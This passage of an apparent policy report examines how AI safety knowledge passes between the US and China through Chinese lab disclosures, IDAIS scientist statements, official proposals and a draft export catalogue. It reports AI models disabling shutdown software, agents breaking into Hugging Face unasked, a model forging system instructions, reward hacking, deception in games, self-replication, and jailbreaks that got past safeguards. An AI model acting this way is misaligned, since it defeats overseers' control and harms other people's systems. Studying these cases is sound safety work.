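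No Chinese paper that Colville examined describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in someone else's systems. The *Straits Times* article reports that a Reuters review of more than 200 documents also found no evidence of an escape. Chinese agents may not yet be capable enough to do these things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saw the same warning signs in the Chinese cases as in American laboratories, but "in less capable systems". Eric Xu of Huawei said that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they encountered such cases, and Chinese regulators told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Chinese incidents might go unreported. Both explanations could be true, though the capability gap will become a less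 convincing one with each new model.

American developers probably learn less from these papers than Chinese developers learn from the Hugging Face reports, which describe more capable agents and a real victim. Still, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's accounts give American developers evidence that the problem is not specific to one company's training methods, and the Qwen team's argument applies to any laboratory that rewards agents by score.

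### Rules that send reports to the state

China's 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious incidents to the government but do not require public disclosure. According to Asia Financial, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised this requirement and China's rules on labelling AI-generated content for giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability, in some respects, than Western firms have. Chinese regulators may therefore know more about their companies' failures than American regulators know about theirs, while the public and foreign researchers know less.

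Colville thinks the rules also make victims less likely to speak out. Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened to it, whereas a Chinese platform in the same position would report to the authorities, and the public might hear nothing more. He adds that information about emergencies of all kinds has become scarcer in China under Xi Jinping.

Separate rules govern vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. AI agents have become good at finding them, so a list of those a model has found is evidence of its ability to attack, though it also helps people repair the software. Z.ai kept such a list for GLM-5.3 on its website and said it contained only flaws that were already public. The company later removed the list and now states on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even a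 laboratory that wants to disclose needs the government's permission. That seems a fair reading, though Z.ai has not said why it made the change.

The state databases may be adequate for software makers, since a report to an official body can still lead to a repair. A list from the developer was far more convenient for outsiders who want to know what GLM-5.3 can do, because it connected each discovery to a named model.

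Official testing has a similar limitation. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology ran in 2025 on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The academy rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. But the academy's reports anonymise most results, so a developer abroad cannot tell which model failed or study why.

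### What outsiders can test for themselves

Li Xiaojian, the head of Fangcun AI, a Beijing company that tests models for safety, has a reply to the charge of secrecy. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, he notes that independent researchers have limited access to the inner workings of closed models and can examine more when the weights are open. Releasing the weights lets anyone test a model, which may be more useful than the company's own account of its tests. Li's point is sound, though his business depends on demand for outside testing.

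Fangcun's work shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a model's safety without its weights. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 tests that Fangcun ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026, using DeepSeek's public online interface and no funding or special access from the company. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

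Anyone could run most of these tests on a closed American model in the same way, and researchers do. *Trump's preemption executive order*, a newsletter issue from the American Center for AI Safety, reports scores for models from both countries on a single risk index. GPT-5.2 came third for safety, behind two Claude models, although it did badly on hazardous questions about viruses. DeepSeek-V3.2 did poorly in every area except a measure of harmful actions in text-based games. In a Chinese experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and elsewhere had agents bid for imaginary contracts. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84 to 88 percent of sessions, and results for the American models were similar.

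However, a company that runs its model online controls who may test it. Researchers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tried an old jailbreaking trick on several chatbots. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's gave them accurate instructions for making weapons and poisons. OpenAI had closed the loophole, and it terminated their accounts after a single such prompt. This reflects well on OpenAI's safeguards, but it also shows how easily a company can stop an unwelcome tester. No company can cut off a researcher who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

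Western institutes have used Chinese openness to test models, although not always through the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute found that a user could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, Colville's newsletter. Developers sometimes respond to outside pressure, as Moonshot did when it reviewed its safeguards after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

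Open weights are still no substitute for company reports. They contain no record of what happened during training, so a researcher who downloaded DeepSeek's model could not discover that it had once tried to forge system instructions. They also do not reveal how a model behaved before its developer added safeguards, or any tests the developer did not publish. METR and Redwood learned what OpenAI's agents had done from records of the agents' work, which the model alone would not have provided.

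Chinese companies may not keep releasing their models' weights either. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed before announcing in July that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, and Chinese leaders have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some AI products. If a Chinese company closed its models and still published as little about safety as most do now, foreign researchers could test the models only through an online service, for as long as the company let them.

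## Do the joint statements of American and Chinese scientists pass on knowledge?

A company's rivals can read its safety report but have no part in writing it, whereas scientists from both countries have to agree on the wording of a joint statement, usually after several days of discussion. Such a statement could pass on findings that one side did not have, set priorities for later research, or only record agreement.

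The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series founded by Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements and gives employers for most of them, which allows a rough count by country.

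| Meeting | Signatories | Working in China | Working in the US (at least) | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 6 | Research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 6 | Safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 6 | Deception |

The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026.

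### Ditchley and the Beijing red lines

The Ditchley signatories met in England shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They warned, in a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), that future systems might escape human control and that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

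The signatories called AI safety a global public good, with "advances in safety shared widely". This is close to diffuse reciprocity, since they did not require an equal return. The four Chinese signatories therefore supported sharing in principle, but they spoke only for themselves, and nobody from a large AI company signed.

Some company leaders did sign the Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed five limits. The Chinese signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The American signatories came from universities and a nonprofit.

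- Without explicit human approval and assistance, an AI system should have no ability to replicate or improve itself. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
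- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of crossing any of the other lines.

The wording of each line determines how anyone could check it. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A model that could copy itself would cross the replication line even if it never tried, so a developer would have to test for the ability before release. The line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, which calls for monitoring it in use. Checks on the other lines depend on the deception line, because passing a test means little if the model can hide what it can do.

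Later cases show how hard the lines are to apply. In Fudan University's replication experiments, the researchers told the models to copy themselves but didn't help them do it. Whether the models crossed the line depends on whether lacking human assistance is enough when they had human approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, but it is unclear whether that crossed a line because the signatories gave no figure for "serious financial losses".

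For enforcement, the signatories wanted countries to make market access conditional on meeting global safety standards, as judged by an international audit. Developers would have to use testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The section on technical collaboration, the part closest to an exchange of knowledge, is only three sentences long. In it, the signatories proposed visiting researcher programmes, safety conferences and workshops, and repeated the call for a third of AI research spending.

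The Beijing statement added little technical knowledge, because it contains no experiments and American developers had already begun testing models for some of these abilities. But it did set an agenda, and others have taken up parts of it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Bengio and Zeng Yi, a Beijing scientist who signed the first three IDAIS statements, support a later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to The Verge Today, the campaign asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and its signatories also include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

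The influence on research is harder to establish. Fudan's paper on self-replication appeared nine months after the Beijing meeting and had "red line" in its title, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety framework uses the phrase to name its category of extreme risk. Both groups probably knew of the statement, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of where they got the idea. There is no sign that any large developer in either country has committed a third of its research budget to safety.

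### Venice and Shanghai

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories went further on how cooperation might work. They asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from competition over AI capabilities. They proposed that developers of powerful models make a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe. They also proposed international funds for research on verification, which would let one state check another's claims about safety without seeing all of its secrets. Possible methods included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

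Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the document is read on its own, but its signatories referred back to the red lines from Beijing, which were more specific.

The most concrete proposal was an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, and those above it would need stronger evidence of safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line, described in a paper later in 2024, serves much the same purpose, and two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the Venice statement. This looks like the strongest case of a Chinese institution using an idea from the dialogues. However, the Venice signatories wrote that their approach built on companies' responsible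 scaling policies, which the Shanghai paper also acknowledges, so the laboratory could have got the idea from Anthropic instead.

The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 came closest to alignment research in the strict sense. The Chinese title of its statement calls for ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems. Its central claim is that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The word "propensity" makes this stronger than the Beijing deception line, which concerned only ability. The signatories supported it with several examples and case studies, and IDAIS summarises three requests:

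- governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, to have testers attack them, and to monitor them before and after release;
- countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards;
- researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety is not something a developer adds at the end.

The case studies summarized existing evidence. The meeting may have been more informative, because some of the people present had worked on the problem. The signatories included Pan Xudong of Fudan, an author of the self-replication study, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which tests its own models for deception. Bowman is the only employee of a large American AI company on any of the first four lists. His private conversations with the Chinese researchers are not on record, so any technical knowledge they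 exchanged does not appear in the statement.

The day after the dialogue ended, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and several partners launched a new framework for company safety commitments in Shanghai. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, the framework extended the December 2024 pledge to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. The organisers must have drafted it before the Shanghai statement was released, so the statement can't have caused it. But two CAICT officials, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the statement, and both held posts in the industry alliance behind the original pledge.

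CAICT's own safety report four months later is a better test of whether the Shanghai statement changed anything. According to Concordia AI, the report listed "alignment resistance" as a category of frontier risk, which is close to the statement's subject. But the report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, so CAICT took up the concept without treating it as urgently as the statement did. Concordia AI's newsletter also mentions a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, to which Brian Tse, another Shanghai signatory, contributed. The paper shows that work on the subject continued, but not that the statement prompted it.

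### London and the turn to misuse

The London signatories, who met at the Royal Society from April 17 to 19, 2026, concentrated on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that the four founders signed along with many other researchers. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very limited resources and no government backing would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously required a state. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the future risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

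The full text, in both languages, is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The statement is the most technical of the five. The signatories reported that in two years frontier models had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to beating them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols and fixing failed experiments, and that by mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This was a useful summary of published studies, but a specialist in either country would probably have known it already.

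For open-weight models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They cautioned that this would slow the spread of dangerous abilities but would not be a lasting solution. They asked developers and researchers to test the method at full scale and release open-source versions of it. This is an unusually specific request to share safety methods, and an American company that met it would help Chinese developers too.

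The signatories wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They wanted countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, to test frontier models themselves, and to set in law the level of cyber ability at which a developer must test a model before release or delay its release. It is too soon to expect laws or standards based on these proposals.

### The glossary and the UN framework

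The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Its main product is a pair of glossaries. Brookings explains that the American and Chinese experts wrote parallel definitions so that each side would know precisely what the other meant. They published the first version in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

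The work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A glossary like this contains no technical findings about AI, but its side-by-side definitions show differences in meaning that are hard to learn from papers. An American can read a good translation of a Chinese text and still misunderstand what it covers, as the many uses of *anquan* show. A single agreed definition would have hidden these differences.

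*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a prize-winning student essay by Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, calls the glossary more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but gives no side-by-side comparison to support this. Li also acknowledges that there is no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. The glossary therefore seems to be used mostly by people who attend such dialogues.

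The World Internet Conference framework, published in November 2025, has a clearer route to officials, though only on the Chinese side. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, organises the conference. Zeng Yi led the framework with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts contributed. It calls for agreement on risks that could threaten human survival, and for emergency procedures that could halt a dangerous experiment or a model's deployment.

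It also proposes shared tools and platforms for safety testing, with the United Nations at the centre, because only a small group of countries takes part in joint testing. These platforms, if built, would pass on practical knowledge rather than opinions. Concordia AI thinks the framework could influence the regulator, but the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. The framework is better evidence of British and Chinese cooperation than of American participation, since its two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge.

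### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus is closer to a research agenda. The first edition, published in mid-2025 after a conference hosted by the Singapore government, had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to China Focus. It set out which safety problems researchers should work on, and was more specific than the IDAIS statements on technical matters. It called for "uplift studies", which measure whether a model makes a malicious user more effective, according to The Decoder. It also prioritized specifying exactly how a system should behave, because small mistakes in stating a goal can lead to reward hacking, deception or power-seeking.

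Both countries' researchers have since published on those problems. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking fits the agenda well, but the companies had strong reasons of their own to study agents that cheated in training, and there is no evidence that the consensus led them to the subject. An agenda that describes what researchers already want to do will look influential even if it has no effect. Better evidence of influence would be a funder citing the consensus in a call for proposals, or a laboratory starting work on a neglected topic because of it.

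The *International AI Safety Report* passes on more technical knowledge than any of these documents, because its purpose is to summarise research for governments. Bengio and colleagues describe risks, safeguards and the limits of those safeguards. They also explain that tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some exploit loopholes in tests. The report gives Chinese officials and students a reviewed summary of the evidence, so they don't have to search through hundreds of papers, many of them American.

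China had a small role in writing the report. The Chinese government nominated a representative to the advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but had no power over the content. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no company from mainland China, so Chinese developers' unpublished experience was less likely to enter the report than that of their American rivals.

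The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated panel members. Americans still did much of the work, since several of the writers came from universities such as Stanford, Harvard and MIT. American knowledge entered through individuals and companies rather than through the government. China had an official nominee but few writers.

### Who signs, who pays and who listens

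The same people work on several of these projects. The first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people, six of whom signed all four. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Yao advises the report and sits on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Stephen Casper of MIT helped write both documents. Because of this overlap, the documents' agreement that loss of control is a serious risk does not amount to several independent confirmations.

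A small circle has some advantages, since its members are senior enough to meet officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that after the Beijing meeting the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. During the Shanghai dialogue the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, met visiting experts including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The circle is also widening, as 11 of the 32 Shanghai signatories had not signed an earlier statement. A more serious gap is that nobody from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements. These firms know the most about how frontier models misbehave in training, and a dialogue without them cannot pass on that knowledge.

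Critics can also point out that private foundations pay for much of this work and already regard AI safety as a global public good. The Berggruen Institute, for example, funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and co-hosted the Venice meeting. A funder committed to cooperation is unlikely to organise a meeting that concludes cooperation is unnecessary. Yaqi Li replies that private money protected the exchanges from politics. American and Chinese climate cooperation depended on support from national leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew it in his first term, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through a trade war and two changes of president.

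The doubts about the Chinese signatories' independence are harder to answer. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice minister, and CAICT is a government think tank. A Western co-author may not know whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or an official one, and Li accepts that this limits what they can do together. Two CAICT officials signed a warning that AI systems were already undermining their creators' control, but CAICT then ranked loss of control below more immediate problems. The officials may have been expressing their own views, or their signatures may not have committed them or CAICT to anything.

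Closeness to the state also helps, because what these people learn is more likely to reach officials. Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan have all signed IDAIS statements, and all three lead CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA describes it as an example of AI safety ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. Some official Chinese statements also resemble those from the dialogues. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American nonprofit, quotes one Chinese statement about ensuring that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". The Ditchley signatories had asked for rapid shutdown procedures in 2023, though Chinese officials could have reached that idea without them.

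Similar influence is hard to find in Washington. In 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI and removed "safety" from the name of its AI safety institute. Li argues that the researchers who attend these dialogues work largely apart from the analysts who brief Congress. If so, the statements have been a better channel to Chinese officials than to American ones, even though Americans helped write them. The governments' talks in 2026 may give American officials more reason to read the statements.

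The best argument for the dialogues is Li's suggestion that Washington should regard them as "intelligence, not concession". A participant learns which risks Chinese experts take seriously and which proposals they are willing to support in public. For example, Yao and Zhang signed the London text, which calls for testing models before release and delaying release where necessary. It describes both measures as particularly important for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. Chinese companies have built much of their international reputation on releasing such models, and an American who knew only those releases would not have guessed that two of China's most prominent AI scientists favoured these limits.

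## How do Chinese official proposals describe shared safety research?

The Chinese scientists who signed these statements spoke for themselves. The Chinese government has made its own proposals for international cooperation on AI since 2023, and most of them include some promise to share. Officials have been fairly specific about sharing tests and information on threats, but have said little about sharing research results. In October 2026 they also drafted export rules for AI, so the promises can now be compared with what Chinese law would let a laboratory send abroad.

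### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is a short list of principles. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that they should share knowledge about AI and make the technology available as open source. It also calls for countries to exchange information on governance, supports discussions at the United Nations about an international AI body, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. It does not address safety research separately, so a government could publish its models, keep its safety tests secret and still claim to have followed the initiative.

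The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide mainly for regulators and companies in China, is more technical. Its first version, in September 2024, called for a mechanism to share information about AI risks and threats, and for spreading good practice internationally. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. If a developer in Hangzhou reported a dangerous flaw through such a mechanism, the report would go first to Chinese authorities and perhaps to other Chinese companies, and someone would still have to decide to tell the Americans.

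The most detailed offer came in July 2025, when the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists its safety provisions, and three of them would involve sharing something:

- platforms for safety testing that several countries use, with each country recognising the others' results;
- a global framework for sharing information about threats;
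- international exchanges on good safety practice.

The plan also calls for more spending on interpretability, transparency and safety research, and for safety guidelines for open-source developers. It does not promise that China will publish the resulting research.

Mutual recognition would require the most joint work. If a model passed a test in Shanghai, testers in another country would accept the result without repeating the test. To trust it, they would need to know the questions and how the Shanghai testers scored the answers, so the two sides would have to share a good deal of practical knowledge. The meaning of *anquan* would also be a problem, because an American tester could accept a pass under China's generative AI standard as accurate and still learn nothing about loss of control.

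The plan's framework for threat information did not name an office that would pass this information to other countries, although China's incident-reporting rules already bring some of it to the government. Concordia AI found the same problem with the plan as a whole. The conference issued it rather than the central government directly, and no ministry took public responsibility for carrying it out.

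At the conference in 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, called for international collaboration, particularly on frontier safety research, standards and policy. He also publicly confirmed that CnAISDA's founders had government support. But the conference's ministerial meeting, which more than 30 countries and international organisations attended, focused mainly on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Risk was on the agenda, but the official summary gave it little space.

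At the same conference, CAICT released a revised version of the December 2024 safety pledge, which 22 companies had signed by then, up from 17. In a new seventh commitment, they promised to contribute to "the exchange of experiences and best practices" in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Of the 2025 texts, this came closest to a promise by developers to share safety knowledge.

CAICT had started collecting the companies' practices that March and published short summaries of 43 of them. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with no detailed account of what any single company did. An engineer at an American laboratory would learn far more from DeepSeek's own accounts of reward hacking.

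### "Open source and openness"

At the same conference on July 17, 2026, Xi endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) in AI development and governance. The *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers took this as support for open-weight models, and Alibaba announced two days later that its newest Qwen model would be open. AI Under Heaven's *The World AI Conference, UK AISI Tests the Frontier, and Kimi-K3* argues that the newspapers read too much into the speech. The slogan first appeared in China's 2017 policy on AI, where it seems to cover the sharing of any research or technology that could help China's AI development. The state news agency Xinhua used it in March 2026 for open-source chip designs.

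If the slogan is that broad, it covers safety research but doesn't guarantee access to any particular item. A laboratory could follow it by publishing alignment papers while keeping its best model closed, or by releasing its weights without publishing any safety results. Most Chinese developers now do roughly the latter.

The speech was more specific about help for poorer countries. Xi promised 5,000 new AI training opportunities for people from developing countries, and centres for applying AI in partnership with the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. Around the same time, the NDRC published a plan to build up AI capacity worldwide, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published one for an "ethical" governance framework. The Cyberspace Administration's plan proposed international cooperation on trustworthy AI agents,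 including safety rules that would apply throughout an agent's life.

Laboratories in both countries are working on the subject of that last proposal. The others are mostly about using AI. A country without its own AI industry may get more from trained staff and working software than from a paper on deceptive models. The emphasis on use therefore suits the countries Beijing is addressing, but it offers less to an American alignment researcher.

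Foreign minister Wang Yi presided over the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members, the day before Xi's speech. When premier Li Qiang first proposed such a body in 2025, Chinese media listed three aims for it: cooperation on innovation, development that includes poorer countries, and coordinated governance. Safety research would fall under coordinated governance, if it was included at all.

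Membership may make it easier to obtain Chinese technology. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reprints the Ministry of Commerce's answers to questions about its draft export rules. The ministry promised to further ease and support exports of technology that members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Unlike open publication, this help would be for members. For example, a Chinese institute with an unpublished system for testing models might be able to supply it quickly to a member state while an American university waited for a licence. The university could do little about this unless Washington joined.

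### Who should disclose first?

In the same answers, the ministry restates a condition from the 2023 initiative, that cooperation should rest on "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit". Chinese diplomats have used versions of this formula since the 1950s. In 2026 the ministry applied it to joint work on the spread of dangerous AI technology and on loss of control. Taken literally, "mutual benefit" requires both sides to gain but not to match each other item for item, so it is closer to diffuse reciprocity than to a trade.

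The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked research institute in Beijing, says that countries can cooperate on safety without sharing model parameters and that American firms should disclose their risks first.

The first point is reasonable, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked from the agents' records. It also suits both countries, because American companies want to keep their weights private and Beijing may want the freedom to close some Chinese models later.

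The demand that Americans go first also has some logic, because their models are more capable and new kinds of failure are likely to appear in them before they appear in Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of serious incidents, so on a generous reading the Americans have already met the condition, though hardly in full, since they still choose what to publish. If CICIR's view were official policy, China would be expected to make the next disclosure.

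Official spokespeople blame American restrictions for poor cooperation. On November 16, 2026, after the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed "small circles", according to Hong Kong news agency 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The same day, Washington published a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop the chips from reaching China. Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips* quotes Mao's colleague Guo Jiakun calling it another case of "overstretching the concept of national security".

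An American ban on selling processors doesn't stop anyone from reading about alignment, though it can affect safety research indirectly because some tests need a lot of computing power. The complaint about the ban is also weak because a month earlier Beijing had itself proposed controlling exports of AI technology on grounds of national security.

### The draft export catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies to the list. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment.

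Part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export with the ministry. This includes exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision in which the ministries required registration while a list was still in draft, and suggests that they are gathering data before deciding what to license.

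The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 AI entries for prohibition and 17 for restriction. Restricted technology needs a licence. The table shows the entries closest to AI safety and frontier models, as summarised by the international law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed status | Threshold or scope |
|---|---|---|
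| Systems that verify whether media are genuine, for risks in cross-border transfers of Chinese network data | Prohibited | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| AI that writes malicious code and evades detection | Prohibited | Able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Deepfake detection systems | Licence | At least 98% accuracy and recall |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence | Set benchmark scores |
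| Core technology of frontier models | Licence | Any one of three tests of size, computing power or rank |

A model counts as frontier if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export. The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in a 2023 US executive order and in a January 2025 export rule, which Washington rescinded that May. As of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

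The parameter test covers more models. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones and often use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of a very large model for each request. Training such a model takes few operations for its size, so counting operations understates its scale, unlike counting parameters.

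The ranking test is the loosest. The draft names no ranking body, and the measures include overall performance, worldwide usage, training efficiency and 安全性能, which means either "safety performance" or "security performance". If it means the first, a Chinese developer could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. That would be a strange result for a government that wants to share safety research, but it is presumably a drafting accident, since the aim seems to be to cover any model that leads in something.

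The licence would cover a model's weights, source code, architecture, methods for improving training, and key checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Checkpoints matter to alignment researchers because they can show when a model picked up a bad habit, such as gaming its tests. Few companies in either country release checkpoints, so the rule would block little of the sharing that happens now.

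Two further entries depend on the training data. A developer could not export a model trained on "core data", whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order. A model trained on "important data", a lower category, would need a licence, unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and met other conditions.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the ministry doesn't count those as exports. Testers abroad could therefore keep asking Chinese models dangerous questions. Supplying a model to run on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. The rule is therefore stricter on the kind of access that allows study of a model's internal workings, although open release should face fewer obstacles.

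### Safety tools on the list

Deepfake detection is the clearest example of a protective technology in the draft. It is not alignment research, but Concordia AI counts work on deepfakes as a branch of safety, and deepfakes cause harm in every country.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. A recall of 98 percent means it catches 98 of the fakes, and an accuracy of 98 percent means it misclassifies no more than 20 of the 1,000 videos. A detector that good would need an export licence. A system with only 95 percent on both measures would fall under the outright ban if it was meant to deal with risks in data crossing China's borders. Whether the stricter rule applies thus depends much more on a system's purpose than on its performance.

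One good reason to keep a detector private is that someone with a copy can test forged videos on it and adjust them until they pass. ChinaTalk places controls on detectors midway between those that protect Chinese firms' intellectual property and those that protect the state. But the people best placed to expose a forgery that spreads outside China are outside China. If a Chinese university had the world's best detector, foreign platforms and newspapers would have a strong interest in obtaining it, and the draft gives them no special way to get it.

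The ban on attack tools is easier to defend. Few governments would want software that writes malicious code and evades defences to circulate freely. The ministry said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such software against essential systems, and that the ban would help keep AI under human control. The ministry's concern about misuse matches the one in the scientists' Beijing and London statements.

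The ban could still cover research on such abilities. Colville reads the draft as covering systems with high success rates at escaping sandboxes and copying themselves, but doesn't discuss safety testing. To test whether a model can escape, a team has to build the best escape attempt it can, as the Fudan researchers did when they improved their software for self-replication. The draft would not cover their studies, which are public. A newer and more successful test harness might meet the definition if it could also attack critical systems, and its obvious foreign users would be other safety testers. Akin's summary of the entry includes no exception for them.

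### Papers, open source and automatic licences

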